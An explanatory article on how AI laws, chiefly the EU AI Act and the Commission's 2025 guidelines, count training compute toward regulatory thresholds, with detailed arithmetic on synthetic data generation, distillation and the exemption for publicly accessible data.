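# How AI Rules Count Training Compute: Synthetic Data, Parent Models and What Is Left Out

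## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and why is the total disputed?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic set in an AI law. If training a model took more than that amount, its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a regulator. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication or addition. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and South Korea at 10^26.

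FLOP here means a total, whereas chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI training, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold. Developers reach it in months by running thousands of chips at once.

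### Where the operations go

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of one. Every layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. Running the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a prediction of the next token. During training, software compares that prediction with the actual next token, then works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This second step is called the backward pass. The software then adjusts the parameters and repeats the process on more text, over trillions of tokens.

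The compute needed per token can be estimated from the number of parameters. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 other numbers has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each token, the forward pass uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so this layer takes two million operations, or two per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses this count and triples it to account for the backward pass.

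The reason for tripling is that the backward pass has two jobs. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, sets them out for a single layer. One calculation finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which is what the update needs. Another finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own corrections. Each costs two operations per parameter, the same as the forward pass, and the sum is six. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

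training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Generating text takes forward passes only, so a model that writes D tokens spends about 2 × N × D.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, applies the training formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating 3.3 trillion tokens with the same model would take 2 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating a text therefore takes a third as much compute as training on it if the generating model and the trained model are the same size, and proportionally more if the generating model is larger.

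Both formulas are approximations that leave out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the training formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares a main title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. A more important adjustment is needed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones that process the token.

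### Why lawmakers count operations

Training operations are not harmful in themselves, and Heim and Koessler's case for counting them rests largely on timing. Testing is a better way to find out whether a model is dangerous, but it has to wait until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, because a large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars and is therefore planned carefully. Outsiders can check the total too, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

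Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer might be able to lower its score on a particular test without much harm to the product, but using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. This follows from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Erben and colleagues show this pattern across 231 language models. More compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates assume what they call an optimistic rental price and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Most universities and small companies would not reach a threshold that high.

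SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, contains similar criteria (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple this is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it.

| Where | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
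| European Union (AI Act) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. |
| California (SB 53) | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. |
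| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | 10^26 FLOP | Safety and risk-management duties. |

The EU kept the 10^25 threshold when it amended its AI Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A provider can challenge the EU's presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

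That flexibility suits such a rough measure. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models get a closer look. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives extra scrutiny to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Their argument seems sound, but newer training methods have weakened the link between compute and capability, and the argument also depends on the assumption that everyone agrees on which compute to count.

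### Three costs behind one dataset

When a developer trains a model on text that people wrote, 6 × N × D covers all the computation, because producing the text took none. Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produced, requires computation before the new model's training begins. Someone had to train the generator model and then run it to produce the text. Both steps used operations, and both arguably contributed to what the new model can do.

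Models can pass on their abilities in several ways, and the counting rules treat these ways differently. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the parent model (often called the teacher). The student may learn from the parent's finished text or from the probabilities the parent assigned to each possible next token. A developer can also copy the weights of a base model and continue training from them. An auxiliary model guides the training without becoming part of the released product. The usual example is a reward model, which scores a model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

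A single stage of training can draw on several of these. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI refined its Tülu 405B model. The developers gave prompts to a pool of outside models and to the version of their own model they had at that point, had another capable model grade the answers, and trained on pairs of better and worse ones. Training on those pairs took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the forward passes that the method requires through a frozen earlier copy of the model. The original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much.

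Proportions like these explain why older counts could stop at pre-training, the long opening run over a vast body of text. Heim and Koessler recommended this in 2024. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, usually added around 1% to the total, and the largest case they knew of added about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training compute alone, and measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would have been a heavy burden. People had written most of the text, so little compute from generating text needed counting. Stopping at pre-training left out hardly any operations, but it missed gains in capability. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that later enhancements could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

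AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations and later trained on the outcome. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the training about 10^11. Generating the data therefore took about 540 times as much compute as training on it, so a count limited to the training step would have left out more than 99% of the total.

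Language models have since moved some way in that direction, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempted answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) breaks down the compute used in one common version. Writing each token of an attempted answer takes two operations per parameter, assessing it with a reference copy of the model takes another two, and the update takes the usual six, so four in every ten operations fall outside the update. This stage is also taking a larger share of total compute. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training, and they admit they probably would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

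Synthetic data can also transfer ability to a student model with little compute, at least when only the student's training is counted. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45% to 68%. This added about 2% to the compute used in its original training. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to score 80% on that test. The result covers one narrow skill, and small models still appear to lack the broader reasoning of large ones. It is hard to establish how much the largest commercial models are trained this way. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

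The same model, with the same risks, can fall above or below the EU's threshold depending on which compute is counted. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the new model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Generating the text takes another 8.1 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25 and puts the model over. Adding the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train Llama raises the total to 5.2 × 10^25.

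None of these totals is clearly right. The lowest treats text from a powerful model as if producing it took no compute. The highest would count all of Llama's training compute toward every model trained on its output, so even a tiny model could count as one of the most advanced in the world. Counting only a fair fraction would require knowing how much of a generator's training compute ends up as better data, and Erben and colleagues point out that nobody has a reliable way to work that out. The middle total is hard to check because an auditor who looks at a dataset cannot easily tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. The EU's legislators nevertheless named "synthetic data generation" among the activities to count, while California's list does not include it.

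## What is the European Union's general rule for what counts?

The EU's legislators set the threshold in an article of the AI Act but explained how to count towards it only in the preamble. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The article does not define "cumulative". Under Recital 111 of the preamble, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", as long as they take place "prior to deployment". The recital gives three examples: pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

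Generating synthetic data changes none of the new model's weights, so the legislators evidently wanted a wider total than the 6 × N × D of the training run. They also set an end point, so the total excludes the computation a released model uses to answer its users, even where longer computation produces better answers. The recital still leaves much undecided, because its list is not exhaustive and almost everything an AI developer does with its chips is intended to improve a model.

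### One term, two definitions

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) closes part of this gap. Under paragraph 118, "training compute" for a model without systemic risk means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative total. The cumulative total also applies when a provider is determining whether its model has systemic risk.

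Under the general rule in paragraph 119, providers should count toward the cumulative total "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", including any that directly contributes to updating the weights. The Commission chose a general rule because training methods are too varied, and change too fast, for a complete list. The rule covers future compute because providers have to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

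The narrow definition is mainly for a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models have basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Many companies have to check whether they are covered, and the Commission wanted to keep that check simple by counting only weight updates. A developer can then usually estimate compute from just the number of parameters and training tokens. The wide definition is for the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which far fewer developers come near.

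A provider comparing its model with 10^25 FLOP always uses the wide count, because the instruction is to use the cumulative total when assessing a model. This removes most of the apparent circularity in paragraph 118, which makes the right definition depend on whether the model has systemic risk, when that depends largely on the count. For the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model trained on text from Llama 3.1 405B, the wide count is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes generating the text, provided the text is not publicly accessible.

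Paragraph 118 can exaggerate the difference between two models' training compute. Suppose two developers each spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on updating weights, and one spends 3 × 10^24 on generating private training data while the other spends 5 × 10^24. Their cumulative totals are 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25. The first model's training compute is recorded as 6 × 10^24, because its cumulative total is below the threshold and the narrow definition therefore applies. The second model's is recorded as 1.1 × 10^25. The recorded figures differ by more than 80%, although the cumulative totals differ by only about 22%.

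The circular definition also fails to settle at least one extreme case. Suppose a hypothetical model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens of private text, all generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Updating the weights takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes 1.2 × 10^25. On the narrow count, the model falls below 10^23 and does not look general-purpose, so the 10^25 threshold, which covers only general-purpose models, does not apply. On the wide count, it exceeds both thresholds. Each answer is consistent with the definition that produced it. The Commission can still resolve the case, because it calls the 10^23 figure "indicative" and will look at what a model can do. The case is far-fetched but not absurd, since the Commission's own examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens.

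"Cumulative" also means that compute is counted throughout a model's life. In the Commission's view, that life begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider is part of the same model, even after release. Providers therefore have to keep tracking the total. If a model is released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training would take it over the threshold. This is a little hard to reconcile with the recital's phrase "prior to deployment", although each updated version can be read as having its own deployment.

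### The experts' two questions

The outside experts who advised the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a different test. Erben and colleagues built on the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of measurement principles from an association of leading AI developers. For any computation whose status is unclear, they would ask:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

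Computation counts toward the total if the answer to either question is yes. Ordinary training counts under the first question, and methods such as AlphaGo Zero's self-play count under the second. AlphaGo Zero's search for good moves produced positions that reflected how the program played at that moment, and they would have been much less useful for training a different program. The experts would therefore count the search in full.

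The experts leave out most synthetic data because other developers can reuse it. A developer can store generated text, train on it a year later and use it again for a model of a different design. The experts compare this to preparing a standard dataset, which nobody counts toward the compute of the models trained on it. Inputs that depend on the current state of the model being trained have little use elsewhere, so the compute used to generate them counts toward that model alone.

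Erben and colleagues applied this reasoning to Tülu 405B, which AllenAI refined using pairs of better and worse answers. They left out the prompts, answers and grades because they classed them as reusable. They counted the forward passes that calculated the probability a frozen copy of the model assigned to each answer, because those probabilities would be no use for training any other model.

The threshold is meant to predict what a model can do, and a model learns just as much from a text whether or not ten other models also train on it. Reusability is therefore a better basis for dividing a bill than for deciding what counts toward the threshold. The boundary is also less clear than the two questions make it seem. AllenAI's own model, as it stood at that point, wrote some of the Tülu answers. Those answers seem to meet the condition in the second question, but the experts classed them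 as reusable data.

The experts also wanted to spare developers from tracking small items. If several operations together made up less than 20% of total training compute, a provider could certify this and skip the detailed accounting unless the regulator asked for it. The experts based the 20% threshold on the imprecision of compute estimates. Across 23 models, estimates based on hardware use and estimates based on model design differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of two such estimates differs from each by about 18%, which the experts rounded up to 20%.

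They argued that errors of this size matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But such errors can determine whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. If a provider left out a fifth of a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would report 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and instead allows a margin of error on the overall estimate.

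### Why the Commission could not follow its experts

The experts' test and the Commission's rule give the same answer for most computation, but they differ on non-public text generated by another model. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the experts would count 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the Commission would count 1.4 × 10^25. They also differ on mixture-of-experts models built from several trained models. The experts would normally count only the largest of those models, while the Commission counts the training behind all the weights used.

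Erben and colleagues called their approach "inclusionary by default", but the default covers only computation that contributes directly to weight updates, so it is much narrower than the Commission's rule. They recommended that developers leave out synthetic data generation, but conceded that it should count under the law because recital 111 lists it.

The Commission had less freedom than its advisers because guidelines can interpret a law but cannot amend it. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles, and "cumulative" is unclear. A guideline that excluded one of the three activities named in the recital would therefore have been hard to defend. The Commission could still narrow one of them, and it did so by exempting publicly accessible synthetic data. The recital does not apply to models without systemic risk, and the narrow definition for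 those models follows the advisers' approach in almost exactly their wording.

The Commission's rule departs from the recital in one respect, because it counts compute that *contributed* to a model's capabilities, while the recital refers to activities *intended* to enhance them. On a literal reading, the recital would count the compute used in a failed experiment, for example, because the developer hoped to improve the model. The Commission leaves it out because the experiment added nothing to the finished model.

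Judging by effect also avoids arguments about motive, which matter most for safety training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting everything a project spends, except on activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues warned against such exceptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. Under the Commission's rule, safety training counts whenever it directly contributes to updating the weights. That seems the better choice, because a developer could describe a lot of fine-tuning as safety work and an outsider would struggle to show otherwise.

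### What changed between April and July 2025

The Commission reached this rule in about three months. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a consultation on 22 April 2025 and closed it on 22 May. The Commission presented a revised version to the member states on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July.

In the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), whether compute counted depended on where the work came in the development process. Compute counted if the work was part of training or fed directly into it. It did not count if the work came before the large pre-training run or involved software added around a finished model to improve its performance. The same passage seemed both to include and to exclude generating synthetic text, which feeds directly into training but often happens before the large run begins.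 The July rule avoids this contradiction because it does not refer to timing.

| Computation | April consultation paper | Experts' test | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private text with another model | Counts, by estimate if necessary | Does not count | Counts |
| Generating text that is publicly accessible | Counts, by estimate if necessary | Does not count | Does not count |
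| Small test runs before the main run | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count if people only learn lessons from them |

The July text counts more computation in principle than the April paper but has more exceptions. The Commission added a list of computation that providers may leave out, including the training of parent models used in distillation, which the April paper did not mention. The Commission says the list gives examples and may change as technology evolves.

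Two other changes affect who has to count compute. The AI Office first proposed 10^22 FLOP as the mark of a general-purpose model. The Commission raised this to 10^23 after deciding that some of the models behind the lower figure were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the two texts, that the Commission also dropped the legal presumption attached to the figure and now calls it an indicative criterion.

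The other change is that, in the final text, a model remains the same model however much further training its own provider adds. Under the AI Office's proposal, a provider that modified its own model with more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP would usually have created a distinct model, with its own systemic-risk assessment. The one-third figure still matters when another company modifies the model.

### Legal force and enforcement

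The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model counts only weight updates, gets 6 × 10^24 FLOP and does not notify the Commission. The Commission would count 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It could then designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer for failing to notify. In court, the developer could argue that Article 51(2) covers only computation used for training and that a recital cannot widen an article. The argument might succeed, but the court would have to set aside an example that the legislators named in the recital.

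A provider whose model has crossed the threshold may still argue that the model is not among the most advanced. In assessing that argument, the Commission considers how far the total exceeds 10^25, along with evidence such as test scores. How synthetic data is counted could therefore affect the strength of the provider's case.

The counting rules are easier to change than the threshold. To alter the 10^25 figure or add other indicators, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation authorised by the AI Act. It can amend or withdraw the guidelines that contain the counting rules by itself, and it has promised to review them when experience, technology or court rulings require it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the July 2025 text was formally a draft until the Commission had it translated. By May 2026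 the Commission's website offered the text in all 24 official languages and still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept the threshold. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately.

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

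The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties to evaluate those models and reduce the risks.

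## How is the compute spent on generating synthetic data counted?

Paragraph 120 of the European Commission's guidelines applies the general rule to synthetic data. A provider that trains a model on such data counts the forward passes that generated it, unless the data is publicly accessible. The provider also counts the forward passes that generated any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer could not have selected those 10 without generating the others.

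The instruction applies only to the cumulative total, since the narrow count for models without systemic risk leaves out data generation.

Developers discard a lot of what their models write. In rejection sampling, a developer has a model answer the same question many times, checks the answers with a program or another model, and trains only on the ones that pass. Discarding the rest is worthwhile because the answers that pass are better than the model's average answer.

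### How filtering multiplies the cost

Filtering adds a divisor to the earlier estimate of 2 × N × D for generating text. Suppose the generator has G active parameters, the developer keeps T tokens for training, and the keep rate k is the share of generated tokens that survive the filter. Then:

generation compute ≈ 2 × G × T ÷ k

Training a model with N active parameters once on those tokens takes 6 × N × T operations. The ratio of generation compute to training compute is therefore G ÷ (3 × N × k). If the two models are the same size, generation takes a third as much compute as training when the developer keeps all the text, the same amount when it keeps one token in three, and more than three times as much when it keeps one in ten. Training on the same text twice halves the ratio, because the developer generates the text only once.

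The table below uses the same model as before, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, but now only part of the text is synthetic. Training the model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the number of useful tokens from Llama 3.1 405B that would bring the total to the EU's threshold.

| Share of generated tokens kept | Generation compute per useful token | Multiple of the cost of training on it | Useful tokens that bring the total to 10^25 FLOP |
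|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP | 1.35 | 4.9 trillion |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP | 2.7 | 2.5 trillion |
| 10% | 8.1 × 10^12 FLOP | 13.5 | 490 billion |
| 1% | 8.1 × 10^13 FLOP | 135 | 49 billion |

If the developer keeps 1% of the synthetic text it generates, this model would reach the threshold with synthetic text making up half a percent of its training data. A count based only on the finished dataset would miss 99% of the compute used to generate that text.

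The keep rate has to be measured in tokens, not samples, because wrong answers are often longer than right ones. A developer that keeps 10% of its samples may keep only 5% of its tokens. The generator also processes its instructions and any source text. If it turns a 1,000-token web page into a 500-token summary, it processes 1,500 tokens, three times as many as it writes. Processing the page is part of the forward passes that generate the summary, so it should count too.

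Paragraph 120 does not mention the compute used to grade samples. It should count under the general rule, because grading determines what the model learns from. The exemption for purely diagnostic work, such as testing a finished model, does not seem to apply. If a grader as large as the generator reads every sample once, it roughly doubles the compute spent on the synthetic data.

It is also unclear when discarded samples count. Paragraph 122 exempts experiments in generating synthetic data "that fail and whose results are discarded". Suppose a developer tries five sets of instructions, generates a million samples with each and trains only on the samples from the best set. The four rejected batches could be failed experiments, which do not count, or part of a single dataset with a keep rate of 20%, which counts in full. Under the Commission's reasoning about the 100 samples, the answer seems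 to depend on whether the developer needed the rejected output to select the rest. Comparing five large batches looks like selection, while a short trial that ends before full-scale generation begins looks like an experiment.

The resulting figure measures the compute used to generate the data, which is only loosely related to the data's value. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B solves a type of problem half the time, while a model with 8 billion parameters solves it once in a hundred attempts. If all attempts are the same length, generating a correct solution takes about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per token with either model, counting the failed attempts. If the small model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, its correct solutions would take ten times as much compute but be no more useful for training the student model. Ordinary training compute has a similar flaw, since an inefficient training run also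 uses more operations.

### How much compute real pipelines use

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. *The EU Is Trying to Regulate AI*, a blog post dated 2024 that nonetheless discusses the April 2025 draft guidelines, gives rough estimates of the compute. Generating the samples took about 5.92 × 10^19 FLOP, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 1.44 × 10^19, and Alibaba's original training of that model took about 1.62 × 10^23.

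The author does not list the assumptions behind these figures, but the first two fit an average of 1,000 tokens per sample. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing 800 million tokens takes 2 × 37 billion × 800 million, or 5.92 × 10^19 FLOP. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same tokens for two passes takes 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP. The estimate therefore includes no compute for discarded samples, and 1,000 tokens is short for a reasoning model's written working. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek kept one in four, generating them would have taken 20 times as much compute, or about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That would still be less than 1% of the compute used in Alibaba's original training.

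At its rated speed, an A100 chip would need about 53 hours for the lower estimate and about 1,050 hours for the higher one. Real generation takes longer because a chip generating text one token at a time is often waiting for data from memory. An estimate of operations based on GPU hours will be too high unless it allows for this waiting.

The author also applied a definition that the Commission later changed. The estimate was meant to test whether DeepSeek had modified Alibaba's model enough to take on a provider's duties, which generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The author followed the April draft and included the compute used to generate the samples. The July text excludes that compute in this case, because the original model has no systemic risk and the narrow definition applies. The modification therefore counts as 1.44 × 10^19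 FLOP, against a threshold of 5.4 × 10^22 (a third of 1.62 × 10^23). DeepSeek is far below the threshold under either definition. However, the author was wrong to conclude from this that the fine-tuned model would not be general-purpose, because the one-third test only determines who is responsible for a modified model.

Generating DeepSeek's synthetic data took about four times as much compute as the fine-tuning, because the generator was so much larger than the student. Both took a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training, and the same is true of much larger models. AllenAI trained Tülu 405B on about 150 million tokens of better and worse answers. Even if a model of Tülu's size had written all of them and AllenAI had kept only one token in ten, generating them would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% of the compute used in the original training.

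Generating larger fine-tuning datasets can add a few percent to a model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues make what they call an educated guess that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training. If a model of the same size had written all the examples and Meta had kept one token in ten, generation would have taken about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of pre-training. Adding 3% makes no difference to Llama, which is well above the EU's threshold, but it would take a model at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP over that threshold.

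Synthetic data has a larger effect on the count when developers use it for pre-training. A developer can use 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, to generate about 1.2 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B, or 13.5 trillion with R1, before any filtering. Developers do train on this much text. The Commission gives the example of a small model trained on 36 trillion tokens. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of this text is synthetic or how much compute was used to generate it.

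### The exemption for publicly accessible data

Paragraph 122 exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The Commission says this is because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for text that a developer collects from the web, because the developer cannot reliably tell which pages are synthetic or know how many drafts were generated and rejected to produce them.

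The reason is weaker for datasets that come with a description. Someone who uploads a synthetic dataset to a public repository often names the generator, and anyone can count the tokens. The blog post on DeepSeek raised the question of whether the generation compute would still count if a developer downloaded the 800,000 samples instead of producing them. Under the July text, it would not count if the dataset is publicly accessible, even though a developer could easily calculate the minimum compute used from R1's size and the length of the samples.

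The stated reason for the exemption does not apply when a developer generates the data and then publishes it. The developer knows which text is synthetic and which model wrote it, and should be able to tell from its logs how much it discarded. Yet the exemption depends on whether the data is accessible, and the Commission included no exception for data whose origin the provider knows. On the plain wording, the developer may leave the compute out. In the example of the 100-billion-parameter model trained entirely on text from Llama 3.1 405B, publishing the text would reduce the count from 1.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model.

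The Commission could defend the wider exemption on grounds of fairness and openness. Once a dataset is public, any developer can train on it, and it would be odd for the creator's model to have a higher count than an identical model trained by someone who downloaded the data. Publishing data also helps researchers. But neither argument concerns how capable the model is. A better rule would exempt only data that the provider neither generated nor paid someone else to generate. Under the current text, a provider that followed the plain wording would have a good defence if the Commission objected, although the incentive to publish data to gain the exemption is itself a problem.

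### What "publicly accessible" requires

The Commission does not define the term in its guidelines. However, its section on open-source licences explains "access" to mean that anyone interested can obtain a model without payment or other restrictions. Reasonable security measures, such as verifying users' identities, are acceptable if they do not discriminate unfairly. This definition applies only to licences for models, but it would also work fairly well for data. A dataset behind a paywall would not qualify, but one that required a free account probably would.

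The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published six days after the guidelines, uses a similar term. Providers use this form to tell the public what kinds of data they trained on. It defines a "publicly available" dataset as one that a third party compiled and that anyone can download for free, whole or in predefined chunks. The data may still be subject to copyright or to licence terms that forbid its use in training.

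Under that definition, a developer's own published dataset would not qualify, because no third party compiled it. But the same definition cannot apply to the counting rules. It also excludes web pages that a provider collects itself, which the template puts in a separate category, and the exemption makes the most sense for those pages. "Publicly accessible" must therefore be the broader term. The template does show that the Commission can distinguish a provider's own data from other people's, which makes the lack of such a distinction in paragraph 122 more noticeable.

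If a company collects answers from a public chatbot and does not publish them, the forward passes that generated them count toward training compute. Anyone can use the chatbot, but the answers the company collected are still private.

Two other questions remain open. The first is when the data has to be public. A provider's duties begin when the total meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The compute for a dataset that is private at that point should presumably count, and publishing the dataset a year later probably could not undo the classification. The second is how to count the compute when a developer publishes the 10 samples it kept but not the 90 it discarded. Paragraph 120 covers discarded samples only where the training data is not publicly accessible, and in this case the training data is public. The compute for all 100 samples therefore seems to fall outside that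 paragraph, although the general rule could still cover the 90 unpublished ones.

The Commission may settle such points in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarizes later answers from the AI Office, reports that the Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies. The Office expected these discussions to intensify after August 2026, and it expected to use its formal powers when they did not achieve enough.

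### Data from another company

Under paragraph 120, the forward passes count no matter who performed them. A developer that buys a private synthetic dataset, or pays for access to another company's model and trains on its answers, must therefore include operations that ran on someone else's chips. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer cannot measure these operations from its own hardware records, particularly when the generator is a closed model available only through an online service.

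A customer of such a service usually knows how many tokens it received, because it pays by the token, but it seldom knows how many active parameters the model has. Generating a trillion tokens would take 10^23 FLOP with a model that has 50 billion active parameters and 10^24 with one that has 500 billion. If the customer's other training compute comes to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, using the larger generator would put the customer's model above the EU's threshold, while using the smaller one would keep it below. Reasoning models may also generate thousands of reasoning tokens before a short answer. If the service returns only the answer, the customer has to use its bill to find out how many tokens the model generated.

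A buyer of a finished dataset knows even less, because the seller may not reveal which model generated the text or what share of the output it kept. If that share could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, the compute used to generate the dataset could vary by a factor of 100, and the unknown size of the model adds further uncertainty.

The guidelines let providers use any estimation method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the total is accurate to within 30%. Even a poor estimate of the compute used to generate bought data will fit within that margin if the data accounts for only a small part of the total. But a provider that bought most of its training data from an outside seller may be unable to meet the standard honestly without the seller's help.

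The Commission dealt with a similar problem for companies that modify other people's models. If such a company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, it may instead compare its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold. The guidelines contain no substitute figure for purchased data. The Commission could provide one for buyers who cannot get the real numbers, for example by assuming a standard generator size and a standard share of generated data that is kept. If the resulting compute estimate were somewhat high, buyers would have a reason to ask for the real numbers and sellers would have a reason to provide them. Until then, the most practical solution is a contract that requires the seller to state the total operations used to produce the dataset, which it can do without naming its model.

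### The case for counting none of it

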